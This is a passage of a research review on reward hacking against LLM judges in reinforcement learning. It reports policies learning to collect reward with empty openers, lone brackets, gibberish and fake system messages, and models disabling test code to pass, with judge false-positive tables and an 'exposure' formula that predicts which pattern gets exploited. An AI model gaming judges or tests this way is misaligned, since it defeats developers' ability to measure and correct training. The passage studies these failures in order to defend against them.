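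A policy can't easily recover from this state. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of bare openers and 60% of real attempts. Each update then favours the opener. Once the policy writes little else, real attempts can become common again only if the judge accepts more than 90% of them. These runs had a KL penalty, which Wang's lacked, but it was too weak to prevent the collapse.

A judge's overall error rate is a poor predictor of whether this will happen. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes random mistakes from systematic ones, which a policy can learn to trigger. In its controlled experiments, some lopsided error patterns made training collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate only made it level off early.

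### Which judges accept empty answers

The researchers next tested a range of judges on ten fixed strings. Some were only punctuation or a blank, and the others announced a solution without giving one. They paired each string with about 18,000 questions from five collections, from school mathematics to general science. The judges saw the question and the reference answer. The researchers instructed general-purpose models to answer No if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every Yes was a false positive.

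The table gives the average false-positive rate and the highest rate for a single string on a single collection. The last column shows accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of whether judges can tell if ordinary answers match a reference.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst false-positive rate | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
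| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| General-Verifier (trained for grading) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |

The 72B Qwen judge was five points more accurate than its 7B relative on ordinary answers, but it accepted empty answers about five times as often. A developer choosing on accuracy alone would have picked the judge that was easier to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) likewise found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that policies exploited a fine-tuned verifier more often than the less accurate model it came from.

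For training, the worst rate matters more than the average, because a policy can exploit the judge with a single string. General-Verifier was fooled 9.7% of the time on average, but one opener fooled it on 87% of competition mathematics problems.

The last three judges in the table were leading commercial models in the first half of 2025 and are now several generations old. Their rates are evidence that the weakness was not limited to open models, but can't be used to predict how current systems behave. Some newer models do much better. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B accepted a reasoning opener on only 1.5% of problems. The improvement may come from greater capability or from training on published examples of the problem.

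These results are strong evidence against the out-of-reach step, the inference that a far more capable judge errs only on answers the policy rarely or never writes. The 72B judge graded ordinary answers well, but it rewarded empty answers, which are among the easiest things for a language model to produce.

### Why a larger judge might do worse

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, climbed sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model's low rate does not make it a good judge, because its agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on ordinary answers was only 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 7B and 14B models scored 0.85 and 0.92.

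The researchers suggest a different explanation for each part of the curve:

- The 0.5B model looks for literal differences between the two texts, so it rejects an empty answer along with many good ones.
- The 1.5B and 3B models notice loose similarities in meaning but cannot check them carefully, so they accept too much.
- The 7B and 14B models can make the comparison and remain cautious.
- The 32B and 72B models tend to solve the question themselves. They then compare the reference with their own solution, find that the two agree, and answer Yes without properly checking what the policy wrote.

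The researchers present the last explanation as a hypothesis. It came from watching Claude 4, which sometimes solved the question and openly made this wrong comparison. They rarely saw the other models do so.

They tested it by removing the question from the prompt, so the judge saw only the response and the reference answer and could not solve the question itself.

| Question collection | 72B judge, with question | 72B judge, without question | 7B judge, with question | 7B judge, without question |
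|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH (harder problems) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME (competition problems) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended reasoning) | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

The mathematics results fit the hypothesis well, but the open-ended reasoning result does not, because the 72B judge still accepted half of the empty answers when it had no question to solve. Removing the question also helped the 7B judge, which supposedly doesn't have the habit of solving it. Size alone also doesn't explain why the mid-sized Qwen models were harder to fool, since the 8B Llama judge was almost as easy to fool as the 70B one.

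*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often ignored the new reference when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The problem was worse for widely known facts, and stronger knowledge could intensify it, so a judge that knows more can be worse at comparing two texts. Changing the prompt helped only to a limited extent.

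In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to grade answers to questions about images. They withheld the image from the judge, and also the target answer when the judge only had to extract the policy's answer for a program to check. On 250 responses with no final answer, the judge's false-positive rate was 11.5%. It rose to 14.1% when the judge could see the image and to 15.7% when they withheld nothing. Accuracy on regular responses stayed at about 95% throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference. However, the increases are small, and many of the responses contained the right answer somewhere in their working, so they are less clear-cut cases than a response with only an opening phrase.

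The self-solving explanation is consistent with Zhou's finding that judges improved greatly when they had to solve the problem first. Zhou's judge had to compare its own answer with the policy's. If the explanation is right, the 72B judge compared its own answer with the reference instead, which gives no information about the policy's response.

### More reasoning did not reliably help

The researchers also asked four of the judges to think step by step before answering. Each judge gave five verdicts, and the majority decided. They made both changes at once, so the effect of each change alone is unknown.

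For the 72B Qwen judge, the average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the worst rate rose from 90.9% to 97.0%. The improvement came mainly from multi-subject questions, where the rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3%. On school mathematics, it rose to 95.5%. The 7B judge's average rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The 8B Llama judge's rate fell from 82% to about 8% on competition problems but barely fell on school mathematics.

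The self-solving hypothesis could account for part of this pattern. With reasoning and voting, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 87.6% of empty answers on GSM8K, 51.6% on MATH and 4.2% on AIME. For a model of its size, GSM8K is also the easiest of the three and AIME the hardest. If the judge works out the right answer and sees that it matches the reference, the extra reasoning can make a mistaken Yes more likely. The judge has no such match on problems it cannot solve.

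Developers therefore cannot assume that more computation per verdict makes a judge safer. The effect depends on how the judge uses the computation, and these judges were not told to write down the policy's final answer before comparing it with the reference.

### A cheap repair

The researchers fixed most of the problem with extra training data. They sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task and describes how the solution will begin. They labelled all 20,000 fragments "No" and trained Qwen judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the original set plus these fragments, in a single pass.

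One repaired judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and the other 0.8%. The highest acceptance rate for any string on any collection was 5.4%. None of the ten test strings appeared in the training data. The training fragments were full sentences, yet the judges also rejected bare punctuation, so they had evidently learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases.

Ordinary training on grading examples, rather than the 20,000 fragments, may account for most of the drop in the average false-positive rate from the untrained model's 12.6%. An earlier 7B judge, from the team that had created the original 160,000 examples, already averaged only 1.1%. The fragments made a clearer difference to the worst-case rate, which was 11.5% for the earlier judge.

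The repair also did not make the judges too strict. The repaired 7B judge was 94.5% accurate on VerifyBench, slightly better than the unrepaired 72B model, and it agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. For this kind of error, a modest amount of suitable training data helped more than a tenfold increase in parameters.

But the researchers knew what to repair only because a training run had already failed. The failure was also easy to spot, because the answers became very short and nearly identical. The plausible but wrong sums that Wang's policies learned to write would have been much harder to notice, and there is no equally simple way to produce negative examples of them.

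### Do the repairs hold up in training?

Rejecting known strings in a fixed test is easier than withstanding a policy that keeps producing new answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automated graders and noted that the repair with truncated answers had been tested only offline. The researchers who repaired the judges concluded that they were safe as a source of reward, but did not report training a policy against them. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tried defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

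One of the seven did so with a different judge. When a policy trained on MATH problems against the original judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into completely empty outputs and within about 170 steps. So the collapse under the 72B judge was not a fluke, although a policy that trains against a vulnerable judge doesn't always find the weakness.

The researchers then searched for strings that fooled the judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few collapsed runs had produced most of the total. Across two datasets, all eight collapses caused by false positives disappeared. But a new search found other strings that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

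The repaired judge was still exploitable in the strict sense, because a dedicated search could find errors in it. But the policy did not learn to exploit those errors enough to collapse during these runs. This is the kind of practical protection expected under the reachability argument, but it came from training on known errors, not from a larger capability gap. The evidence covers only one pairing of policy and judge, and the policy might have reached the remaining errors in longer runs.

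Yu and colleagues also used an imperfect judge successfully. Even with safeguards, the judge accepted 18% of responses written to fool it. They trained a 30-billion-parameter policy against it for up to 1,000 steps, and the policy's average score on 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to as much as 78.2. However, they chose the best checkpoint from each run, so this result doesn't rule out a later decline.

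The number of errors a repair removes is a poor measure of its value. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, counted as pairs of a question and a wrong answer the judge accepted. One repair blocked a single string that worked on every question, and the other blocked a different string for each question. Both scored the same on a fixed test, and the judge's reward stayed above 97% during training with either one. But blocking the universal string led to much better results at the higher of two learning rates. About 32 points of the difference came from the policy carrying a habit from one question to another. At the lower learning rate, this effect was only about 2 points and could have been zero.

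An empty opener is one such universal string. Each time the judge accepts it on one question, training makes the policy more likely to use it on all the others. Even a small set of negative examples can therefore be very valuable if it removes such a string.

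## Predicting which of a judge's errors a policy will find

Knowing which strings a judge wrongly accepts isn't enough to predict which of them a policy will learn to write. Huang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to grade mathematical answers. They then used the original and fine-tuned versions as judges in separate runs, each of which trained a 7-billion-parameter policy. A program first compared every answer with the reference, and the judge graded only the answers the program rejected.

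Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on such answers. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall, the share of right answers that it accepted, rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge. After about 450 steps the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish. On one problem the right answer was 0.3, and the judge reasoned that the bracket was a set containing 0.3. Training with the original judge gave better results even though it was less accurate. The policy's best average score on six benchmarks was 57.3 with the original judge, 55.6 with the fine-tuned one and 55.0 with the program alone.

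The original judge was also flawed, with an average false-positive rate of 12.3% on 13 kinds of junk answer, compared with 18.8% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original. This is a form of the reachability argument, but it explains little here, because writing "{" takes no skill and the same starting policy learned to do it in the other run.

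### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues offer a better explanation, based on the policy's exposure to each pattern. They calculate exposure per training step:

exposure = answers per training step × propensity × false-positive rate.

The result is the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per step at the start of training. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that makes up 4% of its answers, and that the judge accepts 63% of the time, has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5. A pattern that makes up 0.3% of its answers has an exposure of about 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would exploit the first kind of pattern before the second.

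They tested this on a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and 14 answer patterns that contain no mathematics. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues, including lone symbols, gibberish, fake system messages and bare claims that the answer is correct. The last was the empty opener that the 72-billion-parameter judge had rewarded in a run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

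1. The researchers fixed one string for each pattern and measured each judge's false-positive rate for it on 471 problems.
2. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the fixed strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the doses, so that every string had each dose once.
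3. They sampled 4,000 answers from each version on each set of problems to measure how often it actually wrote each pattern.
4. They recorded the exposures and then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 problems and eight answers to each per step. The judge saw the reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward.

Rotating the doses makes this a causal test. The judge's false-positive rate for each string is the same in all three versions, so if a different pattern wins when the doses change, propensity must be the reason.

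Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

### An audit of seven judges

The table gives results for six of the judges. Accuracy is on the policy's ordinary answers, with right and wrong answers weighted equally.

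| Judge | Parameters ÷ policy's | Accuracy | Examples of false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B (trained for grading) | 0.33 | 98.5% | no string above 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B (the original judge in Huang's comparison) | 1 | 93.3% | "Thought process:" 37%, "{" 13% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier 1.5B (Huang's fine-tuned judge) | 1 | 97.9% | "{" 63%, "Thought process:" 61% |
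| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 1 | 96.7% | a claim that theorems prove the answer 90%, a fake system message 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.7 | 98.7% | "Thought process:" 86%, "{" 69% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 23 | not measured | "{" 85%, "Thought process:" 3% |

The seventh, General-Verifier, was the most accurate at 98.8%.

Neither size nor accuracy predicts which judges accept junk strings. The largest judge rejected almost all of them except a lone bracket, which it accepted on 85% of problems. The smallest judge, with a third of the policy's parameters, almost never accepted any of them.

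The audit also shows that an average over similar strings can hide a difference on one string that decides the outcome of a run. In Huang's tests, the original and fine-tuned versions of the 1.5B judge had similar false-positive rates on lone symbols as a group, at 23.6% and 29.5%. On the symbol "{", the rates were 13% and 63%.

The prompt can matter just as much. Huang and colleagues left the question out of their prompt for general-purpose judges, and the 72B Qwen judge accepted lone symbols on only 0.4% of problems. Zhao and colleagues included the question, and the same model accepted about two thirds of their empty answers. The two teams used different problems and strings, but the difference is consistent with Zhao's finding that removing the question helped. An audit therefore has to use the same prompt as the training run.

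### Which pattern won

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the main experiment's 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five, it had neither.

Exposure's advantage over the false-positive rate looks smaller in a broader comparison. When one exploited and one unexploited pattern are chosen at random from the runs with the first four judges, the exploited pattern has higher exposure 97.4% of the time and a higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. An audit of the judge alone would therefore have given a fair idea of which patterns were dangerous, but it would often have been wrong about which one the policy would exploit. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers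 predicted exploitation worse than guessing.

The judges' different false-positive rates explain Huang's puzzle, since both judges trained the same three versions of the policy and nothing else differed. With the fine-tuned judge, the policy exploited a pattern in all three runs on hard problems. With the original judge, it did so in one of three, the only one of those runs where any pattern's exposure reached 1.92. The policy could exploit the original judge without being stronger, as long as it wrote something that the judge accepted often enough.

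The lowest exposure of any pattern exploited in the main runs was 1.92. In the 21 runs that combined a seeded policy with hard problems, the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 13 runs whose top exposure was at least that high, and in none of the other eight. Each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before its use rose sharply. If a pattern needs a few hundred rewards, doubling its exposure should roughly halve the time until exploitation, which is close to what happened.

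The same rule held for the 35B judge, even though it had 23 times as many parameters as the policy. When "{" made up 4% of the fine-tuning examples, its exposure was far above 1.92 and the policy exploited it. When "{" made up 0.3%, the researchers correctly predicted that the policy would not exploit it. The judge's much larger size had closed off most of the 14 routes, but the policy could still exploit the one left open.

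No policy exploited the 0.5B judge. It gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this helps, because a misleading answer can steer a judge's reasoning. In their own training run, a 3-billion-parameter judge of the same kind wasn't exploited either. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's in the checks they reported, up to step 550. These judges had also been trained specifically to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the format may not be the only reason they weren't exploited.

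Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs. In six of them, they seeded only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, and chose pairs in which the pattern with the higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. In one pair, the 7B judge accepted "Thought process:" more often than "{" (86% against 69%), but the policy wrote "{" nearly four times as often. "{" therefore had the higher exposure (4.3 against 1.5), and it won at step 40.

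In the other four runs, a program rejected one pattern, as a developer might after finding a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. When the researchers blocked a pattern that had been exploited before, the policy exploited another, and the block delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps. Blocking known strings one at a time therefore causes little delay if other patterns also have high exposure.

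### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

The researchers divided the problems by how often the policy solved them before fine-tuning. It was right 17% of the time on the hard set and 76% of the time on the easy set. In each of twelve pairs of runs, the two runs differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On the easy problems, the policy did not exploit patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

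Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the junk answers on both sets, so they were not stricter on the easy one. Most of the difference comes from GRPO's normalization, which gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, an accepted answer's reward is 1 − q above average and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage is the first divided by the second, or √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

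If the judge accepts one answer in eight, q is 1/8 and the push is 2.47. If it accepts six in eight, q is 3/4 and the push is 0.54. The same false positive gets 4.6 times the push when it is the only accepted answer in its group as when it is one of six. Some software calculates the standard deviation differently and gives 2.65 for the first case. In the actual runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and almost two thirds on easy ones, so the push was only about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

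The formula covers only the times when the judge accepts the junk answer. When the judge rejects it, the update makes it less likely. Averaged over both outcomes, the push is proportional to

(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

Training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. For example, suppose the judge wrongly accepts "{" 63% of the time. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of the policy's answers (q ≈ 0.21), "{" has an average advantage of about +1.0. On easy problems, where q ≈ 0.64, its advantage is close to zero because the policy's honest attempts are accepted about as often.

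A weak policy may write fewer kinds of answer, which is the point of the reachability argument, but it also has more to gain from each false positive. Conditions for exploitation are best when a weak policy is given hard problems, however capable the judge is. The two sets of problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the contrast.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes related experiments in which a program secretly rewarded a word such as "silver" on top of the reward for following instructions. The word spread fastest when the instructions were almost impossible to satisfy, appearing in half of all answers after 38 steps. It took 58 or 77 steps with moderately difficult instructions, but only about 50 with trivially easy ones. The quick spread on easy instructions differs from the result for easy mathematics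 problems, probably because an answer could follow the instructions and also contain the word, which earned extra reward even when the task was already solved, whereas a junk answer to a mathematics problem earns no more than a right one.

### How rare a pattern has to be

All of these exploited patterns came from seeding. Before seeding, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns, or about one in 9,200. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the total exposure would be below 0.03, about 70 times too low. In three runs with an unseeded policy and the most vulnerable judge, no exploitation emerged. In another run, against Huang's fine-tuned judge, only five of the policy's 76,800 answers matched a pattern.

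These results are some of the best evidence for the reachability argument. A single character could trigger severe flaws in the judges, and the policy still didn't find them in 300 steps. But this protection came from what the policy tended to write, and a more capable judge would have added nothing to it.

Suppose a policy writes a pattern once in 10,000 answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. With 256 answers per step, an average of 256 × 0.0001 × 0.9, or 0.023, rewarded answers per step contain the pattern. Over 300 steps, that is about seven, far short of 234.

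The next table extrapolates this to other propensities and longer runs. Nobody has run the longer experiments, and the table assumes that the policy keeps writing the pattern at its original rate.

| Propensity | Rewarded answers in 300 steps | In 3,000 steps | In 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.7 | 7 | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 69 | 691 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 | 691 | 6,912 |
| 1 in 100 | 691 | 6,912 | 69,120 |

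If 234 rewarded answers are enough, a pattern with a propensity of one in 10,000 would take about 10,000 steps. Increasing either the propensity or the run length tenfold produces ten times as many rewarded answers, so a policy that is safe for 300 steps may not be safe for 30,000.

Assuming a constant rate is probably too optimistic, since each reward makes the pattern a little more common. In the main runs, the winning patterns were rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate before exploitation began. But a very rare pattern may disappear between rewards. Patterns instilled by fine-tuning became less common in training unless the judge accepted them.

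The figure of 234 is also specific to one training setup. In Prime Intellect's experiments, a policy with 1 billion parameters wrote 128 stories per step about an ancient forest and was rewarded for using a planted word. "Copper" appeared in 0.31% of stories before training, or about 0.4 stories per step. At that rate, the policy would have received only about 18 rewards in 45 steps, but by then the word appeared in half of all stories. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% by step 100. Prime Intellect concluded that there is "no safe rarity threshold". Its learning rate was 100 times higher than the one Lyu and colleagues used, all the stories answered the same prompt, and every use of the word was detected. These conditions all favour fast learning, so ordinary runs may not amplify such rare patterns as quickly, but the result shows that the threshold of 1.92 can't be assumed to hold in another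 setup.

Unseeded policies have found empty answers. The policy that exploited the 72B judge discovered its opener without help, and the policy trained against Huang's fine-tuned judge discovered "{" the same way. Batch size may be part of the reason. Huang's policy wrote 8,192 answers per step, or about 3.7 million by step 450, when exploitation began. If it wrote "{" once in 10,000 answers, a judge that accepts "{" 63% of the time would have rewarded it about 230 times. The original judge, which accepts it 13% of the time, would have rewarded it about 48 times. These numbers fit the pattern well, but the one-in-10,000 rate is a guess, and each answer in a larger batch has less influence on the update.

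Models also differ in how readily they cheat, in ways that are hard to foresee. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly difficult to get policies to cheat on coding problems through reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more easily.

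### Seeding by accident

Developers can unintentionally teach a policy to write junk before training it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and a file of test code they could alter. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, but about 1.2% of those passed by cheating. Several models that had not cheated before then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B still did not cheat, and some smaller models cheated on fewer than 20%.

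In a follow-up with three small models and 2,000 examples each, the researchers varied the share of cheating examples. Models cheated earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. The preparation also influenced how a model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B disabled the tests, whereas a smaller model that had learned without examples changed the puzzle's target number.

The tests here were a program, but the same thing could happen with a judge. If developers use the same judge to select fine-tuning examples and then to give the reward, the only bad answers left in the examples are the ones the judge accepts. The policy would start training on that reward more likely to give such answers.

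### What exposure leaves out

Exposure is better at predicting which pattern a policy exploits first than which it exploits later. In three of the four two-pattern runs in which exposure and false-positive rate disagreed, the pattern that lost at first later took over, although its initial exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5. Once a policy answers almost every question with "{", the judge accepts the average answer in a group about as often as "{", so only a pattern that it accepts even more often can become more common.

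Predicting when exploitation will begin is harder than predicting which pattern the policy will end up exploiting. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, analysed 325 coding runs in which policies could cheat on the tests. Some policies that cheated more often before training took longer to reach the point where half their answers were cheats. Policies reached that point sooner when they gave more answers per problem. They also reached it sooner when easy problems came first, perhaps because this left the hard ones, where few honest answers pass, for the end. Repeated runs of the same setup also varied a lot. For a new setup, using the median onset of five real runs to predict that of five others gave an average error of 24%. A simulator that learned from ten runs of a smaller model, including how cheating on one problem encourages it on others, had an average error of 11%.

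It also matters whether the pattern a judge wrongly rewards tends to appear in good or bad answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on scores from a 27-billion-parameter judge, and added a bonus for a planted bias, such as a preference for certain words. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit favoured words at step 116 but self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely to be good, while self-praise was more common in bad answers, so learning to write better answers discouraged it. In two of eight settings the policy never exploited the bias, which the researchers attribute to rarity. Because they planted the biases, the experiment tests how a policy discovers errors, not whether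 a larger judge has fewer of them.

An audit can measure only the patterns its designers included. Even if a judge's errors are rare, they offer a policy reward when it constantly makes the mistakes that the judge misses. In Wang's mathematics runs, even the best judge accepted roughly eight of the smaller policy's ordinary mistakes per step from the start.

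## Stronger judges on open-ended tasks

Researchers can tell when a judge has accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics problem because the problem has one right answer, but a question about a patient's symptoms has many good answers and no reference to check them against. For such questions, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question. A criterion might require the answer to list at least three symptoms of a disease. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last, its reward is 0.7.

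Narrow checks like these should be easier than an overall verdict, which makes rubrics a favourable setting for a strong judge.

### Training with a weak and a strong checker

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI, a training-data company, compared a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each judge checked the criteria in one run per subject. gpt-oss-120b is an open OpenAI model with about 17 times as many parameters as the policy. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, so "weak" and "strong" here refer to how accurately the judges check criteria.

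As a reference, the researchers used a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test questions, and the researchers looked at the criteria that the checker had marked as unmet at the previous checkpoint but now marked as met. They define the exploitation rate as the share of these new credits, counted by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

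| Checker | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong credits before training, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

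With the weak checker, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's reward levelled off, whereas the two rewards stayed close with the strong checker. The weak checker gave two to four times as many wrong credits as the strong one before training, and about seven times as many during training.

The strong checker's steady rate is harder to interpret than the weak checker's rising one. A checker that errs at random will sometimes mark an unmet criterion as met at one checkpoint after rejecting it at the previous one. This counts as a new wrong credit even if the policy has learned nothing. The panel can also be wrong. The model gpt-oss-120b agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its disagreements with the panel may not be mistakes.

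HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, supports the main contrast between the weak and strong checkers. The policy trained with the weak checker improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong checker reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

Under the weak checker, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not reveal the decline. The researchers found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy generate answers with the rubric, then measured how much the policy's probability of those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks while training is working. In all four runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak.

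The researchers also repeated the medical run under the weak checker with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies scored higher with the panel, but the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at every size. They did not try the larger policies with the strong checker, and they ran each setup only once.

### Ordinary errors in smaller numbers

Across the four main runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits and used language models to sort them by cause. They found three groups of similar size:

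- In 36.0% of cases, the checker gave full credit for part of a criterion. A criterion might require two things, for example, and the answer contained only one.
- In 34.6%, the checker credited something that the answer only implied, or a recommendation without the required reason.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific point that the criterion required.

These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both checkers. The strong checker mostly made the same kinds of errors as the weak one, but less often, and a policy can trigger them by giving an incomplete answer. As with Wang's best judge, this is evidence against the out-of-reach step.

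Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested how much a credit depends on the content it is supposed to reward. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion, leaving the general statements around it. Of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Removing the required content reduced credit, but much less than it should have.

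In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the policy to ask where the patient lived, but the policy only said that guidelines differ between regions. The judge still marked the criterion as met.

A single wrong credit of this kind can reverse the direction of an update. If a group's average reward is 0.6 and a wrong credit raises an answer's score from 0.5 to 0.7, GRPO makes that answer more likely when it should make it less likely.

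### What the rubric left out

The Scale AI researchers then tested whether the policy trained with the strong checker had improved. They gave the panel pairs of answers to 500 medical questions, one from the original model and one from the trained policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without the rubric.

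Without the rubric, the panel also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

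The policy never sees the rubric during training, so an easy way to meet more criteria is to mention more things. Not knowing the criteria seems to have been its main handicap. The panel gave the untrained model's answers a reward of 0.75 when the model could see the medical rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Longer answers also leave more room for mistakes. As the policy met more of the "contain this" criteria, its answers contained more false claims, although the proportion of claims that were false did not rise.

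Overall quality fell less with the strong checker, by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak one. The strong checker applied the rubric well, which suggests that much of the remaining decline came from the rubric. On HealthBench, whose rubrics put more weight on avoiding errors, overall quality fell by only 0.24.

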